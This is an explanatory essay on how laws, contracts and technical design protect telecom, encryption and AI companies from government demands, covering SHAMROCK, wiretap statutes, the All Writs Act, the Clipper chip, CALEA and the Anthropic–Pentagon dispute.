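# When binding rules protect companies from their own governments: evidence from telecom, encryption and AI

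## How a law can protect a company from its own government

Governments depend on private companies for much of what they know and can do. Phone companies keep records of who called whom, technology companies store messages and photographs, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers sell models that armies and police forces want to use. Officials can ask for a company's help, pay for it or order it. *Compelled assistance* is a legal order that makes a company help the state by providing data or technical help, or by changing a product. Its usual purpose is *lawful access*, the ability of police or intelligence agencies to read data they have legal authority to obtain. Most compelled assistance is routine. In *Testimony of David R. McAtee II* (2026), AT&T's general counsel told a US Senate subcommittee that the company handles more than 1,000 legal demands a day, mostly subpoenas (written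 demands for records or testimony) from law enforcement.

Companies usually fight rules that bind them. In 2017 American telecom companies, supported by Facebook, Google, Twitter and Amazon, persuaded Congress to remove their privacy obligations to customers, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018). But in 1928 phone companies asked the Supreme Court for a rule in *Olmstead v. United States*, a case about police wiretaps. They argued in a brief that a wiretapper invades a home as surely as an officer hiding inside it, but they lost.

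A law that forbids a company to help with a government request makes it much harder for officials to change the company's mind by arguing, appealing to its patriotism or reminding it who regulates it. The law also binds competitors, so a company that refuses does not lose business to one that agrees.

### What the protection can consist of

A *limit on the state* is a rule that bars officials from demanding or doing something, whatever the company wants. In 1967 the Supreme Court overruled *Olmstead* and held that listening in on a phone call is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. Police have needed a warrant since then, and a willing phone company cannot waive that requirement for its customers.

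A *duty on the company* forbids the company itself to do something and penalizes it if it does. The main American example is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, under which a provider "shall not knowingly divulge" stored messages (text reproduced by the UMKC School of Law). A companion clause covers giving customer records to the government. There are exceptions, including emergencies. Customers can sue a provider that breaks the rule.

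*Immunity for compliance* protects a company from lawsuits when it does what the government asked. The same Act gives immunity to a provider that follows a valid order or subpoena. In 2008 Congress went much further and gave phone companies retroactive immunity for joining a surveillance program that had lacked a clear legal basis since 2001. Requiring a valid order for immunity gives a hesitant company a reason to insist on one, but the company loses most of that reason if Congress may grant immunity later anyway.

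Some protections only help once a dispute has begun. A *right to challenge an order in court* lets a company ask a judge to review the government's demand. Google did this in 2006, when the Justice Department wanted the search queries of millions of users, and had to hand over only part of what the government sought. A *ban on retaliation* stops officials from punishing a company for refusing a demand. In August 2026 a federal judge in California applied such a ban to the US Department of Defense, which had declared the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. The judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

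American bans on retaliation usually come from the First Amendment, but it protects speech, and a refusal to sign a contract may not count as speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) makes this point in its title. It appeared on 25 September 2026, the same day as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

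Companies also rely on two protections that are not law. One is a *contractual limit*, a restriction on use that rests only on an agreement between the company and its customer. Anthropic's restrictions on military use of its Claude models were of this type. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare calls the wider American habit of governing military AI this way "regulation by contract" and judges it "profoundly inadequate".

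*Technical inability* means the company cannot do what officials ask, because it never collected the data, has deleted it, or uses end-to-end encryption, whose keys only the users hold. Samuel (2018) argues in *The New Writs of Assistance* that this protects users better than any later refusal. Stockpiling data gives people some modest conveniences, but if the company loses in court, officials can take the data. The argument applies only partly to AI, because when an agency wants the product itself, the company cannot protect it by storing less data. The nearest equivalent is a model trained to refuse certain tasks, but its maker could retrain it.

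### One request for call records

Suppose an agency without a court order or subpoena emails a phone company and asks for two months of a customer's call records, which show the numbers, times and durations of calls but not what was said. The company would rather refuse. If it has only one protection, its position depends on which one.

| Protection | What the company can answer | What refusal costs |
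|---|---|---|
| Limit on the state: no agency may obtain call records without a judge's order | "You need a judge for this." | Little, while courts enforce the limit. |
| Duty on the company: it may not disclose records without legal process | "We would be breaking the law, and our customer could sue." | Some goodwill. Saying yes is the expensive choice. |
| Immunity for compliance, whatever the paperwork | Nothing useful. The agency can reply that nobody will be able to sue. | Goodwill, with no legal excuse to offer for losing it. |
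| Right to challenge an order | "Send an order and we will ask a court to review it." | Legal fees, then fines for contempt if the company loses and still refuses. |
| Ban on retaliation | "No, and you may not punish us for it." | Possibly the punishment itself, until a court lifts it. |
| Contractual limit: the agency buys data services on terms that exclude such requests | "Our agreement does not cover this." | The contract, and perhaps the next one. |
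| Technical inability: the company deletes call records once it has sent the bill | "We no longer have them." | Nothing extra, until a law requires the company to keep records. |

Actual American law mixes several of these, and the mixture is weaker than it looks. A phone company may not simply hand the records over, but the agency can get them without a judge. Under the Stored Communications Act a grand jury subpoena is enough, and as McAtee explained, prosecutors issue those on their own, without telling the company what they are investigating. A company that ignores one risks contempt and fines. McAtee knew of at least one company whose fine doubled with each day of delay. The company's duty gives the customer a check of the paperwork, which has some value, since AT&T rejects or does not answer, in whole or in part, about a third of the demands it receives.

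*Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) describes how one FBI unit got call records from three phone companies between 2003 and 2006. The unit issued at least 722 "exigent letters" covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. In the letters, it cited an emergency and generally promised that a subpoena was on its way. Often there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had sought a subpoena. FBI staff asked for records on at least 3,500 numbers even more informally, by email, by phone, in person and on post-it notes.

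A legal duty gives a company an excuse to refuse its government, but these phone companies were not looking for one. The statute restricting disclosure was in force the whole time, yet their employees worked in the FBI unit's offices, where agents regarded them as part of the team, and some drafted the letters for the FBI to sign. Customers could not sue over disclosures they did not know about. The FBI ended the practice only after Fine's office exposed it in March 2007.

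### What a refused government can do next

The government's obvious next step is to seek a court order. Where no statute covers the help they want, American officials can turn to the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a court could use the Act to make a phone company help install a device that records dialed numbers, although no statute required such help. By 2015, Samuel notes, the government had used the Act to get Apple phones unlocked at least 70 times.

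A government can also change the law that protects a company, and an ordinary statute can't prevent its own repeal. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that the wiretap statute did not require a phone company to assist the FBI. Two months later President Nixon signed an amendment that added this requirement. Congress had passed it with little debate, in a bill that labeled it a "conforming amendment."

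A government can also keep a law but quietly reinterpret it. Congress banned the interception of phone calls in 1934, the Supreme Court held that the ban applied to federal agents, and the attorney general announced that wiretapping had to stop. In May 1940, President Roosevelt asserted in a secret memorandum that the Court had not meant to cover "grave matters involving the defense of the nation", and he approved wiretaps of suspected subversives. Because the memorandum was secret, nobody could contest its reasoning, which later scholars have found weak. The government soon used wiretaps in an ordinary kidnapping case and against labor unions.

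The government's other ways to pressure a company target its business. A government can take its contracts elsewhere, and few laws oblige it to keep buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. It can also use a statute written for another purpose. When the Pentagon first threatened Anthropic with the supply chain label, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that the penalty is normally for foreign adversaries and would also force Pentagon contractors to cut ties with the company.

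Sometimes officials get what they want without the company's help. In 2016 the FBI dropped its court case against Apple over a locked iPhone because it had found another way to unlock the phone.

### How to tell whether a law made the difference

A company may refuse a government demand and go unpunished for reasons other than the law. Judging whether the law worked requires knowing whether it changed the outcome, how long the result lasted, and what else could explain it.

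Two phone companies' responses to federal subpoenas are a good test of how a law can protect a company from its own government. In 2022 and 2023, the office of Special Counsel Jack Smith, a federal prosecutor, issued subpoenas that covered the phone records of members of Congress. Verizon complied and later said, according to Fox News, that the subpoenas were "facially valid" and listed only phone numbers. AT&T noticed in May 2023 that one subpoena concerned the campaign accounts of two sitting members. Its lawyers asked the prosecutors how the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which shields legislators in their official work, applied. The prosecutors never answered and did not pursue the subpoena.

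The clause helped only where a company knew it applied and raised it, and even then the prosecutors may have had some other reason to let the matter drop. The same clause was in force for Verizon but did not help there. It also did not help in January 2023, when AT&T itself answered two subpoenas for members' personal accounts because it had not recognized the customers' very common names. Verizon has since changed its procedures so that senior executives hear of such requests before any disclosure, according to Newsday.

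It is easier to check how long a protection lasts, and some have been discouragingly brief. The phone company's 1970 victory lasted two months. More recently, Congress extended a law on notifying senators about demands for their official phone records to cover their campaign and personal accounts. Congress repealed the extension while AT&T was still working out how to apply it, before McAtee testified on 10 February 2026.

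Other explanations are nearly always available. Google's stand of 2006 came days before it launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators thought it wanted to polish its reputation on privacy. Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL had complied with similar subpoenas under the same law. When Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and won on appeal in 2016, it was defending a rule that suited the way it had built its data centers. *Cooperation or Resistance?* makes the point that Google and Facebook, whose data moved constantly between countries, would have struggled to comply with the same rule. (Congress rewrote it in 2018.)

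Another limit of the record is that the known cases are those that ended in court, in a scandal or before a committee, so nobody can compute a success rate from them. AT&T's query of May 2023 became public only because a Senate committee investigated years later, and court orders had forbidden the company to tell the affected customers about any of these subpoenas. Qwest, another phone company, turned down the National Security Agency, and its refusal also stayed hidden for years. If AT&T turns away a third of more than 1,000 demands a day, at least in part, then that one company produces hundreds of refusals a day that no historian will ever see. Cases in which companies quietly complied are missing too.

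### Companies as a check, and the objection to it

*Surveillance Intermediaries* (Rozenshtein, 2018) argues that big technology companies can hinder government surveillance as well as make it easier. Scholars had long assumed that they make it easier, since a government can pressure a few large firms more readily than millions of users. But companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook stand between the state and the data it wants, and they have commercial and ideological reasons to resist. They insist on formal procedure, go to court, design products that are harder to search, and rally legislators and the public. By making disputes public, they also draw in courts, Congress and other parts of the executive branch that might not otherwise have examined the surveillance.

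Samuel replied that Rozenshtein had overrated the companies' chances, because governments have many ways to get what they want in the end. The figures for ordinary requests support Samuel's view. In the first half of 2017, Facebook, Google and Twitter each produced at least some data in about 80 percent of cases. Rozenshtein's claim holds up better for unusual demands, which a company can delay and publicize even if it eventually loses.

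The more serious objection, which Rozenshtein raised himself, is that nobody elected these companies, and their views on surveillance can be idiosyncratic. *Surveillance Intermediaries* argues that the answer depends on how a company resists. A company that litigates or lobbies strengthens public control because it leaves the decision with judges and legislators, but one that designs its product so that the police cannot carry out a lawful search has made the decision alone.

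The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, made a version of this complaint in 2026, calling Anthropic's position "undemocratic". Michael said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, and that the Pentagon would not let one company "dictate a new set of policies" on top of that, according to Lawfare. The complaint is weaker against Anthropic than against Apple, because the Pentagon can buy AI models from Anthropic's competitors, whereas only Apple could have built the software the FBI wanted for an encrypted phone in 2016. Still, a company whose limits are entirely its own would find the complaint hard to answer. It would have little force against a limit that Congress had passed, because Michael himself says that agencies comply with those.

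## 1945 to 1986: from informal cooperation to wiretap statutes

From 1945 to 1975, the American telegraph companies RCA, ITT and Western Union gave telegrams to the government under a program code-named SHAMROCK, although Congress had restricted such disclosures in 1934. Section 605 of the Communications Act forbade anyone handling an interstate or foreign message to divulge its contents or existence, and by 1945 the Supreme Court had also applied it to federal wiretappers. The Church Committee, a Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, called SHAMROCK probably the largest government interception program ever to affect Americans. In the program's last two or three years, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

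### How the companies came to agree

During the Second World War, censorship laws gave military censors access to all international messages. That access was due to end with the war. On 18 August 1945, four days after Japan surrendered, the Army sent two representatives to New York to ask the companies to keep supplying the telegrams of foreign governments.

An ITT official "very definitely and finally refused" the Army's request. The Army's representatives then went to Western Union, where a vice president agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled it illegal. On 21 August they returned to ITT and suggested to a vice president that the company would not want to be the only one to refuse. ITT's president agreed the same day, provided the attorney general did not find the program illegal. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

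The companies' own lawyers all advised them to stay out. The executives were apparently ready to ignore that advice if the attorney general would protect them. They had favorable opinions from the Army's and Navy's chief lawyers, but doubted that these would hold up in a civil court. They also worried that the communications union, which had often reported minor breaches of the rules, would report this one. The Church Committee found no evidence that Attorney General Tom Clark gave them the assurance they wanted. ITT and Western Union were nevertheless taking part by 1 September 1945, and RCA by 9 October.

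### Promises instead of a law

By 1947 the companies wanted assurances from the president, the attorney general and the secretary of defense. On 16 December Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he was speaking for President Truman, promised ITT and RCA that they would not face federal prosecution. He warned them that he could not bind his successors. In a public session of the Church Committee (1975), Church said Forrestal had also promised them no public exposure, at least while that administration lasted.

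Officials then tried to change the law. In *Amendment to the Communications Act of 1934, I.D.-184* (1948), the CIA compared four drafts and objected that one did not clearly protect the companies from section 605. The agency preferred its own draft, which covered only foreign intelligence and barred the use of the messages in criminal trials. The draft also avoided mentioning communications intelligence, so that Congress would not debate the subject.

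The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in closed session on 16 June 1948. The vote was not unanimous, and the committee left its chairman to decide whether to send the amendment to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative told the chairman that the department did not want the matter discussed on the Senate floor so late in the session. The bill apparently went no further. In 1949 the companies asked the next defense secretary, Louis Johnson, for the same assurances and got them. As far as the Church Committee could learn, the companies did not ask for assurances again.

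Section 605 failed here because almost nobody was in a position to enforce it. The customers did not know that the government had their telegrams, so enforcement was left to federal prosecutors, who worked for the government that was asking the companies to break the law. Once Forrestal had promised not to prosecute, the companies risked little by agreeing, while a company that refused would have done so alone. The promise may not have been decisive, since the companies had already been cooperating for more than two years when Forrestal made it.

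The duty did make the executives nervous enough to limit knowledge of the program to two or three people in each company and to keep asking for protection. They could have argued that an Army request fell under section 605's exception for a "demand of other lawful authority". But the House Committee on Government Operations, in *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*, noted that the companies had not relied on the exception, and that no court at the time had read it to cover anything except formal legal process.

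### Thirty years without a review

After 1949 the arrangement continued out of habit. The mid-level managers who inherited it assumed that somebody had checked it. RCA had turned over all its international traffic from the start to avoid drawing attention. A former RCA executive told the House committee that if the company had picked out particular lines, "everybody and his brother" would have known what it was doing.

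In the 1960s RCA and ITT moved their messages to magnetic tape, which the NSA could search electronically. The agency began to pick out telegrams of Americans on its watch lists, including people active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. By 1973 the lists held 600 names, according to *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, by the Church Committee investigator L. Britt Snider. The companies never asked what the NSA was doing with the tapes, and the agency did not tell them.

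Western Union was more careful. Its own employees did the copying, and it supplied only certain foreign traffic. One executive recalled finding the NSA's microfilm machine in about 1965 and demanding a written request from the agency, which removed the machine instead. NSA documents date the discovery to 1968 and do not show whether anyone removed the machine. If the executive remembered correctly, demanding a written request achieved more than all the legal advice of 1945. Western Union's participation ended by 1972, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger shut down the rest of the program on 15 May 1975.

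The committee's staff disagreed about how much to blame the companies. Snider wanted to keep their names out of the report because they had acted out of patriotism and without payment, and because naming them would discourage other companies from helping. Chief counsel Frederick Schwarz replied that they had owed their customers privacy. The committee named them, and some people sued, believing the program had violated their rights. Snider later saw intelligence agencies and companies put their agreements in writing, signed by the responsible officials.

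During the investigation, Western Union International, by then a separate company, refused a request from the attorney general. In February 1976 President Ford claimed executive privilege over records that a House subcommittee had subpoenaed, and the attorney general asked the company to withhold them. The company, which had a subpoena from Congress but only a request from the attorney general, handed over an eight-year-old list of NSA targets anyway.

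### The 1968 wiretap law and a phone company in Nevada

Congress rewrote the rules for wiretapping in Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, a year after the Supreme Court brought phone calls under the Fourth Amendment. Police could now wiretap with a judge's order when investigating listed crimes. Illegal wiretapping carried up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

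The law did little about SHAMROCK. It defined interception as acquiring a message by ear, which left out copying telegrams. It also provided that nothing in the new law or in section 605 limited the president's constitutional power to gather foreign intelligence. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that this clause gave the president no new power, but did not decide how much he already had.

The law also did not require phone companies to help with a wiretap. When the FBI wanted one in Nevada, the Central Telephone Company refused to cooperate voluntarily. The trial judge found no authority to compel it, and added that its employees could be prosecuted under Nevada law if the company obeyed an unauthorized order. The Ninth Circuit, in *Application of the United States for Relief* (1970), agreed that courts had no such power. Congress had regulated wiretapping in great detail without including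 a duty to assist, so the judges declined to create one. They wrote that if the government needed that power, "it should address its plea to Congress".

Congress granted the request that July by amending the wiretap law. A judge who approves a wiretap must now, if the government asks, order the phone company to provide "all information, facilities, and technical assistance" needed to carry it out unobtrusively. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court described the amendment as overturning a Ninth Circuit ruling. But the Court also cited Senate remarks from 1969 on the amendment's purpose, so the proposal seems to be older than that ruling. Phone companies could no longer refuse to help, but they had a court order to show customers and state prosecutors.

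### New York Telephone and the All Writs Act

The 1977 case involved pen registers, devices that recorded dialed numbers but not conversations. In March 1976 a federal judge found probable cause to believe that an illegal gambling business was using two phones at an East 14th Street address in Manhattan. The judge let the FBI install pen registers and ordered the New York Telephone Company to help, with payment at its usual rates.

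The company told the FBI which wires served the two phones, but it would not lease the spare lines that agents needed to install the devices somewhere inconspicuous. It suggested that they run their own cables from the apartment instead. Agents searched the neighborhood for four days and found nowhere to do this without alerting the gamblers, who were known to watch for surveillance. The company provided the lines in April, after the courts refused to suspend the order, but kept challenging it. It won in the court of appeals, where the majority feared a "most undesirable, if not dangerous and unwise, precedent" for forcing private parties to help the government.

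The Supreme Court reversed that decision and held that an order under the All Writs Act could bind even a company that had done nothing wrong. It also said that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens. The opinion does not lay down a numbered test, but it relies on these points:

- The company was not too far removed from the case. There was probable cause to believe that criminals were using its equipment continuously, and it was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public.
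- Helping took little effort, did not disrupt the business and came with full payment. The company already used pen registers itself to check bills and detect fraud.
- The FBI had no other way to carry out the surveillance the judge had approved.
- The order fitted what Congress wanted. Congress had meant to allow pen registers, and in 1970 it had required phone companies to help with wiretaps, which invade privacy far more.

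In its last point, the Supreme Court read the 1970 amendment against the phone company. The court of appeals had reasoned that if Congress needed a statute to compel help with wiretaps, it would need another for pen registers. The Supreme Court thought it unlikely that Congress would require help with the greater intrusion but rule it out for the lesser one. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that federal courts have only limited powers, and that these limits matter most when courts authorize a secret invasion of someone's privacy.

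The Nevada and New York companies could both point out that no statute required their help. The argument worked in Nevada because the Ninth Circuit treated the omission from a comprehensive wiretap law as deliberate, but it failed in New York, partly because no comparable law covered pen registers. A company facing an All Writs Act order therefore has a better case if Congress has regulated the subject closely and left out the duty the government wants. Apple later made this argument against the FBI.

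### Written orders and the right to sue

After the Church Committee's revelations, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Act made its own procedures and those in the 1968 wiretap law the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States, and it repealed the 1968 law's clause on presidential power.

A phone company could help the government if it received either a court order signed by a judge or a written certification from the attorney general or certain other officials. The certification had to state that the law required no court order and that the government had met every statutory requirement. Either document had to state how long the help was authorized. Nobody could then sue the company for giving the help the document described.

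This was much what the telegraph executives had wanted in 1945, but it was now in writing, had an end date and carried the force of a statute. A company that had received neither document had a good reason to refuse. The certification is the weak point, because the executive branch both asks for the help and writes the certification. The arrangement also depended on companies insisting on the paperwork, and some did not after 2001.

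By the 1980s a growing share of private communication was data, which the 1968 law did not protect. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 99-541* (1986) explained that the law covered only communications that someone could overhear. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended the wiretap rules to electronic messages and the companies that carry them. Its second part, the Stored Communications Act, barred providers that serve the public from disclosing stored messages. A provider could still disclose a message with the consent of the sender or recipient, in response to valid legal process, or when necessary to deliver the message or protect its own service. It could also give police a message it had come across by accident if the message appeared to concern a crime. Congress added an exception for emergencies in 2001.

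The 1986 Act also set minimum damages for customers who sued, and a defense secretary's promise not to prosecute could not block those suits. A customer could generally recover at least $10,000 for messages disclosed unlawfully in transit. The minimum for stored messages was $1,000, so a company that gave an agency the mail of 10,000 customers without legal process could owe $10 million if all of them sued and won.

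Companies had a complete defense if they relied in good faith on legal process or statutory authorization, but not if they had only an official's private assurance. Customers had two years to sue from when they first had a reasonable chance to discover the violation, so a company could not escape liability by keeping the disclosure secret for two years. But the Act did little for customers who never found out, as happened with the FBI's exigent letters.

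## 1993 to 2006: the Clipper chip and the 1994 wiretap-capability law

By 1990 an American phone company had to help with any wiretap that a judge approved. But the House Judiciary Committee noted in *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) that no court had decided whether the company also had to build a network that police could tap. The question seldom mattered while each customer had a pair of copper wires that agents could find and connect to. Cellular phones, call forwarding and fiber-optic cable made wiretaps harder, and cheap encryption threatened to make intercepted calls unreadable.

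The government dealt with encryption and phone networks separately. In 1993 it offered the industry the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for police, and relied on its own purchases and export rules to get companies to use it. It went to Congress for a law covering the networks, and Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994. Clipper had been abandoned by the end of the decade. CALEA still binds phone carriers, and it also limits what officials can demand of them.

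### How the Clipper chip worked

The Clipper chip was a response to a phone encryption device that AT&T announced in 1992. The device fitted between a phone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the government's standard cipher. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wrote in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would buy it. The NSA hurriedly designed a replacement with a back door, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch by promising to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES models, although no statute required it to do so or gave it a reason to refuse.

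The replacement used Skipjack, a cipher the NSA kept secret. At the factory, each chip received a serial number, its own "unit key" and a "family key" that all the chips shared. The government kept a copy of every unit key in two parts. According to the Department of Justice, one part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to an office of the Treasury. Each part was an 80-bit string. The unit key had a 1 wherever the two strings differed and a 0 wherever they matched, so one string alone was no help in working out the key.

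A call and a wiretap on it would go like this:

1. The two phones agreed on a session key, a fresh 80-bit key for that call.
2. The chip encrypted the session key with its unit key, then added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum. It encrypted this 128-bit package with the family key and sent it along with the call. The package was called the law enforcement access field, or LEAF.
3. The chip at the other end checked the LEAF and refused to decrypt the call without a valid one.
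4. Officers with a wiretap order recorded everything, opened the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number.
5. They took the serial number and their legal authority to the two agencies, and each agency released its part of the unit key.
6. The officers combined the parts, recovered the session key and decrypted both sides of the conversation.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze 1994) showed that little stopped people from using the cipher without sending a working LEAF. The NSA had given Blaze sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key inside the LEAF was genuine. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. A user could feed random LEAFs to a chip until it accepted one,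 which would take about 65,536 tries, and then send that one. Skipjack would still fully protect the call, but police who opened the LEAF would not find the real session key.

The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page. That June, NIST (1994) replied that Clipper had met its basic design objective and was still the only technology of its kind. AT&T executives were unhappy that an employee had found a flaw in a system the company was selling, but Bell Laboratories managers defended his right to publish.

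### Why purchases and export rules were not enough

Blaze himself thinks Clipper would have failed even with a sounder LEAF. It needed special hardware when software could encrypt data almost for free. It also required a growing database of keys that spies would want to steal, and criminals had no reason to choose a cipher the government had announced it could read.

Officials hoped Clipper would become so common that people would use it by default, but they had no power to make anyone use it. In its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185* (1994), NIST called use of the standard "totally voluntary" and said the administration would not propose a law to limit encryption. Even federal agencies could choose not to use it. A Congressional Research Service opinion, cited in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996),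 concluded that requiring Clipper outside federal computer systems would take legislation.

Nearly all the companies and individuals who commented on the standard opposed it. That count overstates independent opposition, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments. But sales were also poor. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its phone devices across four models, two of which did not contain Clipper. Government customers bought most of the Clipper-only units. AT&T, the one company that had accepted the chip, was selling alternatives within three years, and no other company ever brought a full Clipper product to market.

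Export rules gave the government more leverage. American law classed encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a State Department license to sell them abroad. The government generally refused licenses for encryption it could not break, but promised that Clipper products could be exported freely. Blaze says the threat kept strong encryption out of many products. But it could not create demand for Clipper, since foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone whose calls the American government could decrypt. By the end of the decade, the government had given up and relaxed the export rules.

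Encryption hindered police less than they had feared. Blaze points out that in 2010 investigators encountered it in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases, and that it never kept them from the evidence. These figures leave out wiretaps that police never requested, however, and a General Accounting Office official told Congress in 1994 that officers often did not apply for a wiretap when they knew the carrier could not carry it out.

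### The bargain of 1994

The FBI's first proposal, in 1992, was much broader than CALEA. *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992), Senator Patrick Leahy's entry in the Congressional Record, includes an analysis of the draft by a coalition of phone companies, computer companies and civil liberties groups. The draft covered everyone who carried electronic messages, including universities, online services and any business with its own switchboard. They would have three years to make their systems tappable, at their own expense, or face fines of $10,000 a day. The attorney general could grant exemptions, but the draft set no standard for them. The coalition thought this excessive for a country with 138 million phone lines and 856 court-approved wiretaps in 1991.

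In 1994 the FBI made a smaller request and offered more evidence for it. Its director, Louis Freeh, told Congress in March about 91 cases in which technology had obstructed surveillance. When people doubted there was a problem, the bureau cited 183 cases. The largest group, 54, involved cellular systems that could not handle enough wiretaps at once. Freeh conceded that many of the cases concerned pen registers, not wiretaps. The details stayed secret, so outsiders could not check them, but the General Accounting Office confirmed that the technical problems were real.

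Under CALEA, carriers had four years to make sure that they could:

- isolate a target's communications and let the government intercept them without anyone else's;
- isolate the numbers that a call came from and went to, if this information was reasonably available;
- deliver both in a form that could travel over the agency's own lines to a place outside the carrier's premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting the privacy and security of communications that police had no authority to intercept.

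A court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for defying an order to comply. But the court first had to find that police had no other reasonable way to conduct the surveillance, and that the carrier could reasonably comply. If the government failed on either point, the carrier could keep selling a service that police could not tap. The House Judiciary Committee called this "the exact opposite" of the original versions of the bill, which would have barred such services.

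The longest arguments were about money. CALEA authorized $500 million to modify existing equipment, but the industry expected the total cost to be five to ten times higher, according to the EFF's *House Telecommunications Subcommittee Considers Digital Telephony Proposal* (1994). Existing equipment that the government did not pay to modify counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers had to pay for most of what they installed later. The EFF's policy director, Jerry Berman, wanted the government to pay for everything, because officials would then have to justify each new surveillance feature to Congress.

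### Who wanted the limits

The three main limits in the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* are in section 1002(b) of title 47 of the U.S. Code. Under the first, the Act "does not authorize" any law enforcement agency to require a specific design of equipment or services, or to prohibit a carrier from adopting one. Phone companies and civil liberties groups had fought for this. According to *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* (1997), a law journal article, the earlier proposal would in effect have let the Justice Department license new communications technology. Congress left the technical details to industry standards bodies, and a carrier that met their published standards counted as complying with the law. Anyone who found a standard deficient could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to write a better one.

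The second limit exempts *information services*, which in 1994 meant email, online services such as America Online, and internet providers. The computer companies in the 1992 coalition had objected to covering these, and the EFF defended the exemption in 1994. The phone companies had failed to keep the duty off themselves and wanted it to apply to their competitors too. Roy Neel, president of their trade association, told a joint hearing in August that exempt networks would have lower costs and better security, and could take customers from his members. He asked Congress to cover every telecommunications network, according to an EFF account that Farber circulated as *Summary of 8/11 DT Hearing* (1994).

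The third limit is that a carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt". Computer companies had opposed restrictions on encryption in earlier House hearings, and the 1992 coalition had asked whether the FBI's draft would make providers defeat their own encryption. Leahy had told the attorney general and the FBI director that he had "no intention of forcing American businesses to make their computer systems vulnerable". The House committee explained that a carrier could sell encryption without keeping any means of breaking it, so CALEA protected the kind of product that Clipper was supposed to displace.

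The FBI gave up its veto over services it could not tap, and accepted that the law would not cover the internet or private networks. It also agreed that one of the carrier's own employees had to switch on any wiretap inside the carrier's premises, so the FBI could not do it by remote control. Police now needed a court order based on specific facts, instead of a subpoena, to get records of whom a person had emailed. Freeh accepted all this because he badly wanted a law that year, and he called its passage a "drop-dead issue". But he told the August hearing that he expected Congress to look again at the exemption for information services if events showed it was a mistake.

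The wording of the design limit also leaves an opening, because CALEA gives agencies no authority to dictate designs but does not expressly forbid them to seek that authority in another law, such as the All Writs Act. Whether CALEA limits such requests became an issue in 2016, when Judge James Orenstein relied on it in refusing to order Apple to unlock a phone.

### Which limits lasted

The FBI tested the design limit first. It could not write the technical standards, so it took part in the industry meetings where they were written and pressed for features that carriers had never provided. By late 1997 the industry had rejected most of these features, including the ability to keep listening to a conference call after the target had hung up. But the industry had agreed to provide cell phone locations at the start and end of calls, although Freeh had assured Congress in 1994 that CALEA would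 not require location data. Some carriers sent calls as packets of data, and the proposed standard also let them give police whole packets, including the conversation, when police had authority to collect only the phone numbers.

Congress appropriated nothing for CALEA in 1995. In 1996 it set up a fund but barred the FBI from spending it without a detailed plan, and in 1997 it added no money, although the administration had asked for $100 million. These limits slowed the FBI and forced it to publish much more about how many wiretaps it expected to need, so Berman had been right that making officials ask for the money was valuable.

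The FBI then took its remaining requests to the FCC, which in 1999 ordered carriers to add several of the features the FBI wanted. Carriers and privacy groups sued. In 2000 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down four of the features because the FCC had not properly explained why CALEA required them, or how it had weighed their cost and effect on privacy. The court let the rules on location and packets stand. In 2002 the FCC wrote a fuller explanation and restored all four features.

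The exemption for information services shrank far more. CALEA let the FCC treat a company as a carrier if its service replaced "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and covering it was in the public interest. *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a Congressional Research Service paper, describes how the FCC considered from 2004 how to apply the law to new technologies. In 2005, at the Justice Department's request, the FCC used that clause to cover broadband internet providers and internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. The House committee's report had named internet providers among the exempt companies.

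Universities and other groups challenged the order, and in 2006 the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The majority accepted the FCC's view that broadband was a mixed service, so CALEA could cover the part that carried data and still exempt the part that processed information. Judge Harry Edwards dissented because he thought Congress had plainly exempted internet access. Part of the exemption survived, since email, other stored messages and private networks stayed outside the law.

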